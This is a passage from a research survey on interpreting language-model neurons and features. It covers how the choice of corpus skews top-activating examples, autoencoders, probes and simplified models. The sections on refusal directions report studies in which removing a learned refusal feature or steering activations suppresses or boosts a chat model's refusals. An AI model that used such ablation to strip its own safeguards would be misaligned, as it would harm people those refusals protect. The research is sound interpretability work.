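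The 38% overlap between top-ten ranges fits the explanation based on position somewhat better, because it shows that the top sentences in different corpora often have quite different activations. It doesn't rule out polysemanticity, since a neuron could respond strongly to one theme and moderately to another. A more decisive test would compare the top sentences of each corpus with typical sentences from the others.

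Wikipedia's many sentences about songs are another difficulty for the polysemantic explanation. If neuron 221 responded to both songs and opening dates, we might expect some of its top Wikipedia sentences to be about songs, but the pattern there is dates. The neuron might respond only to questions about songs, which Wikipedia hardly ever contains, but then the supposed feature would look very much like a Quora template.

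Random directions also had themes, though nobody trained BERT to use them. The superposition hypothesis can accommodate this, because a random direction would overlap slightly with many features and might pick up whichever of them was common in the corpus. But the result then concerns how sentences are arranged in the space as a whole, which is close to Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation. The two accounts are compatible, and some neurons may well be both polysemantic and affected by where sentences lie in the space.

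One comparison suggests that narrow corpora make neurons look more meaningful than they would on varied text. Elhage and colleagues showed evaluators about 20 text snippets that strongly activated a neuron and asked whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. Evaluators found such a rule for only about 35% of neurons in their ordinary language models, which were trained on a broad mixture of text, whereas 80% of the BERT lists had a pattern. The models, type of neuron and criteria also differed, so the variety of the text can explain only an unknown part of the gap.

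Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their top examples, because these show only whether a neuron has a single theme when it activates strongly. They had studied a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", mostly in descriptions of body parts. After a later normalisation step, unrelated text was much more common among its weak activations. One of the researchers checked this by sorting about a thousand examples, though he knew which were which. In a corpus that hardly ever mentions left or right hands, the neuron's top ten examples would have to come from the weak range, so it could appear to have a completely different theme.

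*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, describes what a neuron would have to do to represent a single concept such as "blue". It would activate strongly whenever the word is "blue" and stay close to zero otherwise, and changing its activation would change how much the model's output is about blue things. Examining the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly tests only a small part of this.

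### What the neurons could respond to beyond real text

Real sentences may activate BERT's neurons far less strongly than is possible. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, sampled 924 neuron positions across BERT's twelve layers. For each, they started from a random artificial word and adjusted it step by step until it activated the neuron as strongly as they could. The average activation was 42.5. When they tried every word in BERT's vocabulary and kept the best one for each neuron, the average was only 1.3, about 3% as much.

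The artificial words did not resemble real ones. The average similarity between an artificial word and the closest real one was 0.124, compared with 0.67 for "sofa" and "couch" and 0.15 for "sofa" and "unit". Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words. They also adjusted inputs to activate groups of 250 neurons that a particular word activates strongly, and the real word closest to the input was the right one for 67 of 100 words. With only ten neurons, they recovered the right word in at most one case.

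This fits the idea that BERT spreads a meaning over many neurons, so that a single neuron's top sentences show only part of how BERT represents it. It is weaker evidence about what neurons do with ordinary text. The artificial words never appear in BERT's input in practice, and Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that they may work by falling in unusual regions of the space, as specially altered images do with image classifiers. They also used single words and measured activations at the word itself, before the layer's final normalisation, whereas neuron 221 is part of the CLS embedding of a whole sentence.

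Neurons inside a model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, may be easier to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with these neurons as with the features found by sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations in terms of a few features. This does not conflict with the result for neuron 221, which, unlike MLP neurons, has no activation function of its own.

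### A few oversized dimensions

Any explanation based on which sentences lie close together depends on how one measures closeness, and in BERT a single neuron can have a surprisingly large effect on that. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings x and y, it is a sum with one term for each neuron:

cos(x, y) = x₁y₁ / (|x||y|) + x₂y₂ / (|x||y|) + … + x₇₆₈y₇₆₈ / (|x||y|)

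If one neuron always has a very large value, its term can outweigh the other 767. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call such neurons rogue dimensions. They measured the similarity of 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles, with and without the neuron that contributed most to it. In BERT's final layer, the similarities without that neuron explained only 21.3% of the variation in the original ones. In the layer before it, they explained 4.6%, so leaving out one neuron almost entirely changed which tokens counted as similar.

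*An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) also reports one dimension that considerably affects cosine similarity in BERT, but none in a multilingual version of the model, so such dimensions are not inevitable. More recently, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports tests on nineteen embedding models in which removing the dominant dimensions showed that they caused the difference between cosine similarity and rank-based measures.

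*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) identifies two outlier neurons, 308 and 381, in the version of BERT that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. A neuron counted as an outlier if, in at least half the layers, the scaling factor and the constant added by the layer's final normalisation were both at least three standard deviations from the average. Neuron 308 has large values in the output of most layers. These neuron numbers apply only to one release, because copies of the same BERT design from Google and from Hugging Face have their outliers in different positions.

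These neurons also affect BERT's performance. When Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on QQP and then switched off both outlier neurons in every layer, its score fell by 13 points from 89.8. Switching off two random neurons had almost no effect. But when they switched off the outlier neurons before fine-tuning, the score fell by only 0.7 points, so BERT can learn to classify question pairs without them.

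Timkey and van Schijndel found that the neurons with the most influence on similarity did not influence the models' predictions to the same degree. The mismatch was severe in XLNet and GPT-2 and milder in BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues may have seen such large effects partly because they switched a neuron off throughout the model, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel changed it in one layer at a time.

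### What the oversized dimensions could distort

This problem doesn't affect the lists for neuron 221. A neuron's ranking depends only on the value at its own position, so a huge value at position 308 doesn't change it.

Lists for random directions are more exposed, because such a direction includes a little of every neuron. Suppose 767 neurons vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and one varies with a standard deviation of s. On average, the share of the variation in a random direction's scores that comes from this neuron is about

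s² / (s² + 767)

With s = 10, the share is 12%. It reaches half only when s is about 28. A neuron with a large but nearly constant value barely changes the ranking, because it adds almost the same amount to every score. It can still dominate cosine similarity, so a large effect on similarity doesn't prove a large effect on the lists.

The measurements that rely on distance could be distorted more. If one neuron varied enough to dominate the distances between sentences, the most distant 1% of Quora's questions might just be those with unusual values for that neuron, and which sentences count as close neighbours could also depend mainly on it.

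There is some reason to doubt that this happened. The rogue dimensions were measured on ordinary tokens from running text, and they are particularly sensitive to full stops and to the first position in the input. Bolukbasi and colleagues used only the CLS embedding, which always comes from the first position, so any special effect of that position would be much the same for every sentence. Nested quotation marks also seem to be a real peculiarity of many outlying questions, whichever neurons respond to them.

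Timkey and van Schijndel's preferred correction is to standardise each neuron by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Subtracting each neuron's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives every neuron the same amount of variation. If the average and standard deviation come from all four corpora together, the sentences keep their order on each neuron, because the same formula applies to every sentence. Neuron 221 would still have song questions at the top of its Quora list and sentences with dates at the top of its QNLI list. Only the distances and the lists for directions that combine several neurons could change.

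### How templates might fill a list

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured where the corpora lie, how token frequencies change, how sentences cluster and what the outliers contribute. The role of templates is an inference from these measurements and from the text of the questions. Two questions with the same template share most of their words, so they will probably have similar embeddings.

If that is right, they must also have similar scores. For any direction v of length 1,

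|x · v − y · v| ≤ |x − y|

so the scores of two questions can never differ by more than the distance between them. Suppose a question about the meaning of a song has the highest score on a neuron, nine others with the same template lie within 0.2 of it, and the best question on any other subject scores 0.3 less. The ten song questions will then fill the entire list. A corpus with only one such question would have produced a list with one song and nine other things, and the researcher might not have seen a pattern at all.

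Ten questions from one template are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. If the template puts one of them at the top, it will almost certainly put the others there too, so they do little to confirm that the neuron responds to songs rather than to the words "What is the meaning behind". Ten differently worded questions about songs would be much stronger evidence.

Whether this happened with neuron 221 depends on how far apart the song questions lie in BERT's embedding space. Different titles could spread them out, since a title may be one word or a whole sentence. We can't tell this from the locality score, because it describes QQP in general and would also rise if near-copies such as the weight-loss questions lay close together. Song questions may have quotation marks around their titles, which could connect them with the distant outliers that so often reach the top, but a shared punctuation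 mark is only weak evidence.

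## Sparse autoencoders, probes and automatic neuron descriptions across corpora

Someone who reads a neuron's top ten sentences can mistake a habit of the corpus for a property of the model, as happened with neuron 221. Some later methods use a language model to write the description. Others replace neurons with directions found with a sparse autoencoder or a probe, or use a simplified copy of the model. Nearly all of these methods still take their examples from a corpus, and their results change with the corpus.

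Most of the evidence comes from web text, chats and code. The main exception is a study of probes that uses questions, but it pairs each question with a passage instead of another question.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in the class notes *Automated Interpretability*, GPT-4 received pieces of text with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of what activates the neuron. GPT-4 then used only the description to guess the neuron's activations on excerpts. A description's score is the correlation between the guessed and real activations. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at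 least 0.8.

The corpus affects both the description and its score. GPT-4 can only describe patterns in the excerpts it receives, and the description is scored on excerpts from GPT-2's own training data. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description could do very poorly on other kinds of text because it only describes a correlation.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Scoring uses ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000" and "2001". The top five excerpts all contain "2000", so the description fits them. The mistake comes to light only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share s of the corpus contains it, the chance of that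 is

1 − (1 − s)⁵ ≈ 5s

If "2001" occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, scoring will catch the mistake about once in 200 attempts.

A narrow corpus would hide errors in the same way. Suppose someone used QQP to describe neuron 221 and score the description. The top five questions would be about the meaning of songs and the random five almost certainly wouldn't, so "questions about what songs mean" would probably score well. The score would include no Wikipedia sentences that could contradict that description.

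Huang and colleagues chose their test sentences to expose such errors. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a description and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered it. They tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. On average, these neurons activated on 64% of the examples that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons.

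GPT-4 had described one of these neurons as responding to reflexive pronouns. The neuron activated on "themselves" in one sentence but not on "herself" in another. It also activated in a sentence about someone twisting a doorknob.

Still, the descriptions contain information, since their average F1 score was 0.56, while descriptions assigned to random neurons scored 0. The test is also strict, because it counts any activation above zero, whereas the top excerpts used for GPT-4's score show only strong activations. Huang and colleagues wrote new sentences to catch mistakes, so their figures don't measure how much a description's accuracy would fall if one ordinary corpus replaced another.

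Vague wording would make it hard to measure whether a neuron's description holds across corpora. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and others, such as "mentions of pizza and related food items", are similarly loose. If a neuron with that description responded to mozzarella in one corpus and spaghetti in another, a generous reader could accept the description both times.

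The descriptions were also poor guides to what the neurons do. Huang and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with those from a different input and checked whether GPT-2's answer changed accordingly. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones.

### Inputs made without a corpus

Baeumel and colleagues avoided having to choose sentences from a corpus by constructing artificial words that activate BERT's neurons as strongly as possible. But each artificial word is a vector, and to interpret it, a researcher has to compare it with real words. For neuron 225 in BERT's last layer, the closest were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting". "Contradictory" and "conflicting" suggest a theme, but their similarities to the artificial word were only 0.19 and 0.16.

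Another way to name a neuron is to find the real word that activates it most strongly. For 99.7% of the neurons, that word differed from the one closest to the artificial input, even though both methods used the same vocabulary and model.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest pulling the artificial inputs towards the region where real words lie. The results would be easier to read, but they would depend partly on which real words define that region, much as top-activating sentences depend on the corpus.

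### How a corpus enters a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will represent only one thing. Given an activation x, the autoencoder calculates a strength for each of its m features. Most of the strengths are zero. It then uses them to build a copy of x:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

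Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is that feature's direction (with length 1), and c is a constant vector. The language model stays fixed while training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce the loss:

loss = average over the corpus of [ |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ) ]

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features for each activation.

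The corpus matters because the loss is an average over its tokens. Suppose a feature is useful for a share p of the tokens. Each time, it reduces the squared error by g and adds λf to the penalty, so overall it lowers the loss by

p(g − λf)

The number of features is limited, so training favours those for which this quantity is large. In an invented example, g − λf equals 2 both for a feature that detects harmful requests and for one that detects line breaks in chemistry texts. If one token in 1,000 of a chat corpus belongs to a harmful request, the first feature lowers the loss by 0.002. In web text, where the share might be one in 100,000, it would lower the loss by only 0.00002. If the line-break feature is useful for one web token in 5,000, it would lower the loss by 0.0004, so the autoencoder would learn it first.

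The corpus used to train a sparse autoencoder shapes the autoencoder's weights but leaves the language model unchanged, so the features may reflect that corpus even before anyone interprets them. Researchers then usually interpret a feature by reading the sentences that activate it most, and those sentences also come from a corpus.

### Training on chats and on web text

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two autoencoders on activations from the middle of the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, using a different corpus for each. One corpus was the Pile, a broad collection of web text, and the other was LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features and trained on 400 million tokens. The table shows how much of the variation in the activations each autoencoder reproduced.

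| Autoencoder trained on | Tested on chats (%) | Tested on web text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| Web text | 75.4 | 80.8 |

On each corpus, the autoencoder trained on the other corpus did six or seven percentage points worse. That figure is an average over all tokens, and the difference is much larger for a concept that is common in chats and rare in web text.

Kissane and colleagues looked for a direction representing refusal. They took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activation for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. Earlier researchers had found that the resulting direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Kissane and colleagues then tried to rebuild this direction from a few features of each autoencoder. They needed more than 32 features from the autoencoder trained on web text to do better than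 a single feature from the one trained on chats.

The two most important chat features activated at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the top web-text features often activated on line breaks in passages about chemistry. This comparison slightly favours the chat autoencoder, because Kissane and colleagues read examples from the chat corpus for both autoencoders, and the web-text features might have been easier to understand on web text. The result for 32 features avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone reading examples.

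The researchers also trained autoencoders on the model's base version, which had not yet been trained to chat. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. For reconstructing this direction, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model version.

A corpus may also be too narrow. In the comments on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a reader asked about training an autoencoder only on examples of refusal. One of the researchers guessed that it would use its spare features for niche combinations of the few concepts available. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if the guess is right, an autoencoder trained on QQP might have separate features for losing weight fast, losing weight in a month and losing weight without exercise. A researcher might then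 conclude that the model makes unusually fine distinctions about dieting.

### How many features recur

Kissane and colleagues trained only one autoencoder on each corpus, so part of the difference could be due to chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. So a feature found with Quora questions but not with Wikipedia sentences isn't necessarily due to the Quora data.

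*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the effect of the corpus with that of chance. Its author trained 73 autoencoders on GPT-2 small and counted a feature in one as matched in another if its direction was close enough to that of some feature there. The figures in the table below are for autoencoders with 12,288 features, and each range covers several comparisons.

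| What differed between the two autoencoders | Features matched (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the random starting values | 55–56 |
| The type of autoencoder | 43–60 |
| The number of active features | 33–56 |
| Corpus: the Pile or RedPajama | 29 |
| Corpus: OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24 |
| Corpus: OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15 |
| Corpus: TinyStories or the Pile | 11 |
| Corpus: TinyStories or RedPajama | 6 |

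TinyStories, a collection of synthetic stories, had the least in common with the other corpora. But even with two broad collections of web text, fewer than a third of the features matched, compared with more than half when only the starting values changed. The corpus had the largest effect of any factor tested.

The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because several features in one autoencoder could match the same feature in the other. The author acknowledges this, and it may partly explain why 55% of features still matched here after the starting values changed, but only 30% did in Paulo and Belrose's experiment. The match rate also depends on the number of features. Autoencoders with only 3,072 features and different starting values matched on 71% to 83% of them.

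The amount of text also affects which features an autoencoder finds. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on samples of different sizes from FineWeb, another corpus of web text, and checked whether each feature also appeared in a version trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a strict match after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet autoencoders trained on even the smallest sample reconstructed the activations almost as well as those trained on the full set.

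By these numbers, QQP seems too small to train a reliable autoencoder. Its questions total roughly ten million tokens, and many of the questions are repeats. An autoencoder trained on it might reconstruct activations well, but training on another sample of questions would probably produce mostly different features.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared autoencoders trained on random samples of activations with autoencoders trained on samples chosen to be as varied as possible. Those trained on random samples reconstructed activations more accurately. But in 79% of comparisons, the varied samples led to features that a language model could describe more accurately, as measured by how well the descriptions predicted activations on new text. How readable the features are therefore depends partly on which activations a researcher selects, even within one corpus.

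Two autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will provably find the same features eventually if they have the same objective over the same population of activations and only one set of features minimises it. Training must also come close to the best solution as the data grows. Training one autoencoder on Quora and the other on Wikipedia changes the population, so the proof gives no reason to expect the same features from both. The proof may not apply even within a single corpus, because more than one set of features may minimise the objective.

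Two autoencoders can contain the same information even when few of their features match. Suppose one has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). No feature in one has a cosine above 0.71 with any in the other, so a threshold of 0.8 would give no matches, even though both pairs span the same plane. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the spaces spanned by features can be similar even when individual features differ. A low match rate therefore matters much more for a claim that a particular feature means "songs" than for a claim about what information the model contains.

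### Probes trained on questions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether some information can be read from them. A linear probe calculates

w · x + b

and answers "yes" if the result is above zero. The direction w and the constant b come from labelled examples. Autoencoders don't need labels, but a probe does, so it can pick up anything that predicts the labels in its corpus, just as a text classifier trained on QQP can.

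In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell from Gemma 2's activations whether a question can be answered. They used 2,000 examples from an extended version of SQuAD, the question collection behind QNLI, which pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage. They also searched existing autoencoders for single features that could tell the same thing. On new SQuAD examples, the probes were right about 90% of the time and the best features about 80%.

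They then tried both on four other question datasets. IDK has questions in the style of SQuAD, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. The remaining two use templates. In the first, someone mentions an article about an actor and asks for the actor's age, which the model can answer only if the actor is famous. In the second, a few equations give the values of some letters, and a final equation may contain a letter whose value wasn't given.

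The results varied a lot. In one of the model's later layers, the probe did well on the equations but badly on the questions about actors. A few of the best features did fairly well on the actors and matched the probe on IDK, but did badly on BoolQ. Performance was generally worse in an earlier layer. A probe can evidently work on SQuAD and one template but fail on another template meant to test the same ability.

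In that earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found other features that worked well for BoolQ, the equations and the actors, so the failures don't show that the model lacks the information. The search on SQuAD had not selected those features. Here the corpus affected which feature the researchers chose after the autoencoder had been trained. Combining several features improved the results on SQuAD but did no better elsewhere than the best single feature.

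They also repeated the experiment with BoolQ as the training set, which could make the results considerably worse. BoolQ's compilers made the unanswerable examples by pairing a question with a passage from another, similar example, so the dataset contains only one kind of unanswerable question.

An extreme, invented case shows how this could mislead a probe. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the passage answers the question and −1 if it doesn't. The second is 3 if the passage and question are about the same subject and −3 if they aren't. In a corpus where every unanswerable question comes with a passage on another subject, the answerable pairs lie at (1, 3) and the unanswerable ones at (−1, −3). A probe that uses the difference between them, (2, 6), gives scores of 20 and −20 and classifies every pair correctly.

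In another corpus, the unanswerable questions are on the same subject as their passages. They lie at (−1, 3) and score 16, so the probe classifies them as answerable. The answerable questions still score 20, so the probe ranks them above the unanswerable ones, and a cut-off of 18 would separate the two groups. The model represents answerability equally well in both corpora, but the probe has mostly learned to detect when a question's subject differs from its passage's.

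A probe trained on QQP to detect duplicate questions could fail in a similar way. Pairs about losing weight are very often duplicates in QQP, so the probe could learn a direction for weight loss and other popular subjects.

Repeating the training doesn't necessarily reveal such a problem. Heindrich and colleagues found that linear probes from different training runs had very similar directions, even though the probes did poorly on some of the other data. They also cite earlier work in which format differences between training corpora could make a probe less accurate. Quora's topic labels and formula tags might have this effect.

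### Simplified copies of a model

Some researchers simplify part of a model until they can understand it, then assume that their explanation also fits the original. A common method keeps only the most important directions among a model's internal vectors:

x̂ = (x · v₁)v₁ + (x · v₂)v₂ + … + (x · vₖ)vₖ

The directions v₁ to vₖ are those along which a sample of vectors varies most. The sample comes from a corpus, so the method may discard a direction along which that sample hardly varies, even if the model depends on it for other text. For instance, a sample of Quora questions would vary very little along a direction that distinguishes questions from statements.

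In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this with small models they had trained. They applied the method to attention, which moves information between tokens. One model had learned to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket. With only four directions, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers.

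Anyone who studied only the simplified version would therefore have underestimated the model. The opposite happened when Friedman and colleagues made each token attend to just one other token, a simplification that requires no corpus. The simplified model slightly outperformed the original on very deeply nested brackets. So a simplification can be misleading even if no data went into it.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement fell most when a model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying a single part of one model reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting than in training produced no noticeable gap. They suggest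 that the surrounding code usually gives the simplified model other clues to the right bracket.

These experiments used small models and no question data, but they suggest that a good match between an explanation and a model on one corpus is weak evidence of a good match on another, especially for precise operations such as copying. Copying also matters for question pairs, since a model has to compare words in one question with words in the other.

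### Broader corpora and wider samples

The obvious remedy is to use a broader corpus. Kissane and colleagues propose training very large autoencoders on varied data, or continuing to train an existing one on text from the area of interest. They also cite a study in which adding text about biological weapons to the training data led the autoencoder to learn more features for that subject. Friedman and colleagues also expect more varied data to help with some of the gaps they found.

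A broad corpus makes a list full of song questions less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the features a researcher finds are the ones the model uses. The Pile is very broad, but it still gave a poor account of refusal because refusals are rare in it. Two broad collections of web text also led to mostly different features. Friedman and colleagues add that a model may represent an important feature only weakly, so that a simplification loses it even when the data includes good examples.

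An easier remedy is to read examples from the whole range of a neuron's activations. This would help with half of the errors that Huang and colleagues describe. If a neuron supposedly responds to reflexive pronouns, examples of its weaker activations might include the doorknob, but they would not include the sentence with "herself", because the neuron didn't activate there. To find that error, a researcher has to look for text that fits the description and check whether the neuron activates on it.

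OpenAI found that neuron descriptions scored better when GPT-4 first generated possible counterexamples and then revised the description using the neuron's activations on them. These counterexamples don't have to come from the original corpus, so they can include things that nobody asks on Quora.

Repeating such work on several corpora is becoming cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the language model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At that price, a researcher could describe the same features once using Quora questions, once using Wikipedia and once using novels, and see which descriptions match.

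### Directions that hold across corpora

Some directions carry over to other data. BERT has a few directions along which a token becomes steadily more common in all four corpora, and some of the features that Heindrich and colleagues chose using SQuAD also worked on equations. The refusal direction is another good candidate. Kissane and colleagues removed the chat autoencoder's best refusal feature from every layer of the model and tested it on 100 harmful instructions from a separate collection. Removing the feature prevented refusals slightly better than removing the original refusal direction.

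The feature came from one set of text and worked on another, so it can't be just a quirk of the chat corpus. But both sets contain requests to a chatbot, and Kissane and colleagues did not check how removing the feature affected the model's other abilities.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment with several kinds of refusal. Each kind had a somewhat different direction in the model's activations, but pushing the activations along any of these directions had much the same effect across datasets. Stronger pushes made the model refuse more often, even when the request was harmless.

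This is strong evidence that the directions affect refusal on more than one kind of text. It also makes it harder to judge whether a finding holds across corpora by checking whether the directions match, because different directions can have nearly the same effect. But the experiment only tests what happens when researchers push the model along a direction. It does not show that the model would refuse ordinary text that scores high along that direction, which is the kind of claim that top-activating sentences are supposed to support.

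## How to test whether an interpretation holds beyond its corpus

Suppose a researcher ranks Quora questions along a direction in a language model, finds ten questions about songs at the top, and writes that the direction "encodes song titles". This could mean that Quora questions that name a song tend to score higher than those that don't. It could also mean that the same is true of text from any source, or that the model relies on the direction when it processes text about songs.

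### Three claims in one sentence

Testing the claim about Quora requires scoring many Quora questions, with and without songs, that the researcher did not use to arrive at the description. The ten highest-scoring questions aren't enough, because they don't show where the other song questions rank. Testing the claim about text in general requires repeating the comparison on other corpora. Testing whether the model relies on the direction requires changing the activation and measuring the effect on the output.

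Evidence from other corpora and experiments on the model can't replace each other. A direction might separate songs from everything else in every corpus even though no later part of the model uses it, and a model might rely on a direction that works only for questions.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung covers associations, where two things occur together. The middle rung covers interventions, where changing one thing changes another. The top rung covers whether the outcome of a single case would have been different if something else about the case had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

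The claims about Quora and about text in general are both associations, and differ only in how much text they cover. Interventions are limited in scope too, so if a researcher changes activations only while the model reads Quora questions, the result is established only for Quora questions.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could suggest more than the method supports. They put "encodes" on the top rung, but ranking sentences by activation gives evidence only for the bottom one. The percentage is rough because language models classified the claims and people checked only some of the results. It falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excluded. Many researchers use "encodes" loosely, and Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers might interpret the wording,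 not whether the findings were wrong.

### How many observations a list contains

Ten sentences from one template are weaker evidence than ten unrelated ones, and survey researchers have a formula for this sort of problem. They need it because people in the same household or school tend to give similar answers. If n sentences come in groups of m, the effective number of independent observations is

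n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here r is how alike the sentences in a group are in whatever the researcher is measuring, such as their score along a direction. It is 0 if they are no more alike than sentences from different groups, and 1 if they all have the same value.

| Ten top-activating sentences | m | r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 1 | – | 10 |
| One template, scores slightly alike | 10 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
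| Two templates with five sentences each | 5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| One template, identical scores | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The effect can be large in real data. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, used 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. The similarity within a prompt was only 0.258, but this reduced the effective number of answers to 407. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the grouping of translations by problem made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 2,500 questions were equivalent to 2,500/1.88², or roughly 700, independent ones. Translations of one problem resemble the rewordings of one question in QQP.

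Adding more sentences from the same templates soon adds little. If a researcher has 300 song questions from 12 templates, with 25 from each and r = 0.5, the effective number is 300/13, or about 23. More questions from those templates can't raise it above 12/0.5 = 24. Ten new templates would be far more useful than another thousand questions from the existing ones.

The formula is only a rough guide for a top-ten list because it describes the precision of an average over a sample, while the list contains the most extreme sentences in a corpus. A researcher also can't estimate r reliably from ten sentences, and has to compare scores within and between templates across the whole corpus to estimate it. Even for ordinary pass rates, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes using the effective number in the usual calculation as a first-order approximation.

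Error margins estimated from few groups tend to be too small. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 groups. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), Anglin simulated data with several texts from each person and found that error margins were accurate only when corrected for both the number of groups and the effective sample size. With only twelve song templates, an uncorrected margin can't be trusted.

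### Removing copies and holding out templates

To test the song claim, the researcher must first state it in a form that could be false. For example, the claim could be that sentences that name a song score higher along the direction than similar sentences that don't. The researcher can then pair such sentences and measure the share of pairs in which the song sentence scores higher. For a direction unrelated to songs, that share should be about 50%.

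The next step is to keep only one question from each group of near-copies, so that the same question doesn't count many times. Quora's duplicate labels connect many rewordings, and a measure of word overlap can find others. Removing them takes little computing time, but the researcher has to decide how similar two questions must be to count as near-copies, and a low threshold will delete some questions that are different.

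Another check is whether a neuron's top questions also appear in the lists for other neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 of BERT's 768 neurons, and a request for songs like one by Noel Gallagher was in the top ten for 40. BERT probably doesn't have dozens of neurons for songs, and both questions are among the most distant from the rest of QQP. The lists for all the neurons had 7,680 places but contained only 4,551 different questions, while filling them at random would have given about 7,500.

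Removing copies does not remove templates, because questions about different songs can share a template without being copies of each other. The researcher therefore has to form the description from some templates and test it on others. If the description came from questions about what a song means, the test could use questions about who wrote a song or which film it appears in. This applies to templates the rule that the strict division of QQP applies to questions, which is that none may appear in two sets.

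Sorting questions into templates by their opening words would be too crude. Bolukbasi and colleagues print three of the song questions that activate neuron 221 most strongly. Two begin "What is the meaning behind" and the third begins "What's the meaning of", so a program might put them in different templates. All three also have doubled quotation marks around the song title, which is another feature the direction could be tracking. The researcher should correct the doubled marks or include song questions without them.

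If the direction still ranks songs higher on the held-out templates, its success does not depend on one stock phrase. This test leaves fewer examples and requires some tedious reading, because capitalization on Quora is so erratic that titles are hard to find with a program. So far, the result applies only to questions on Quora.

### A corpus of another kind

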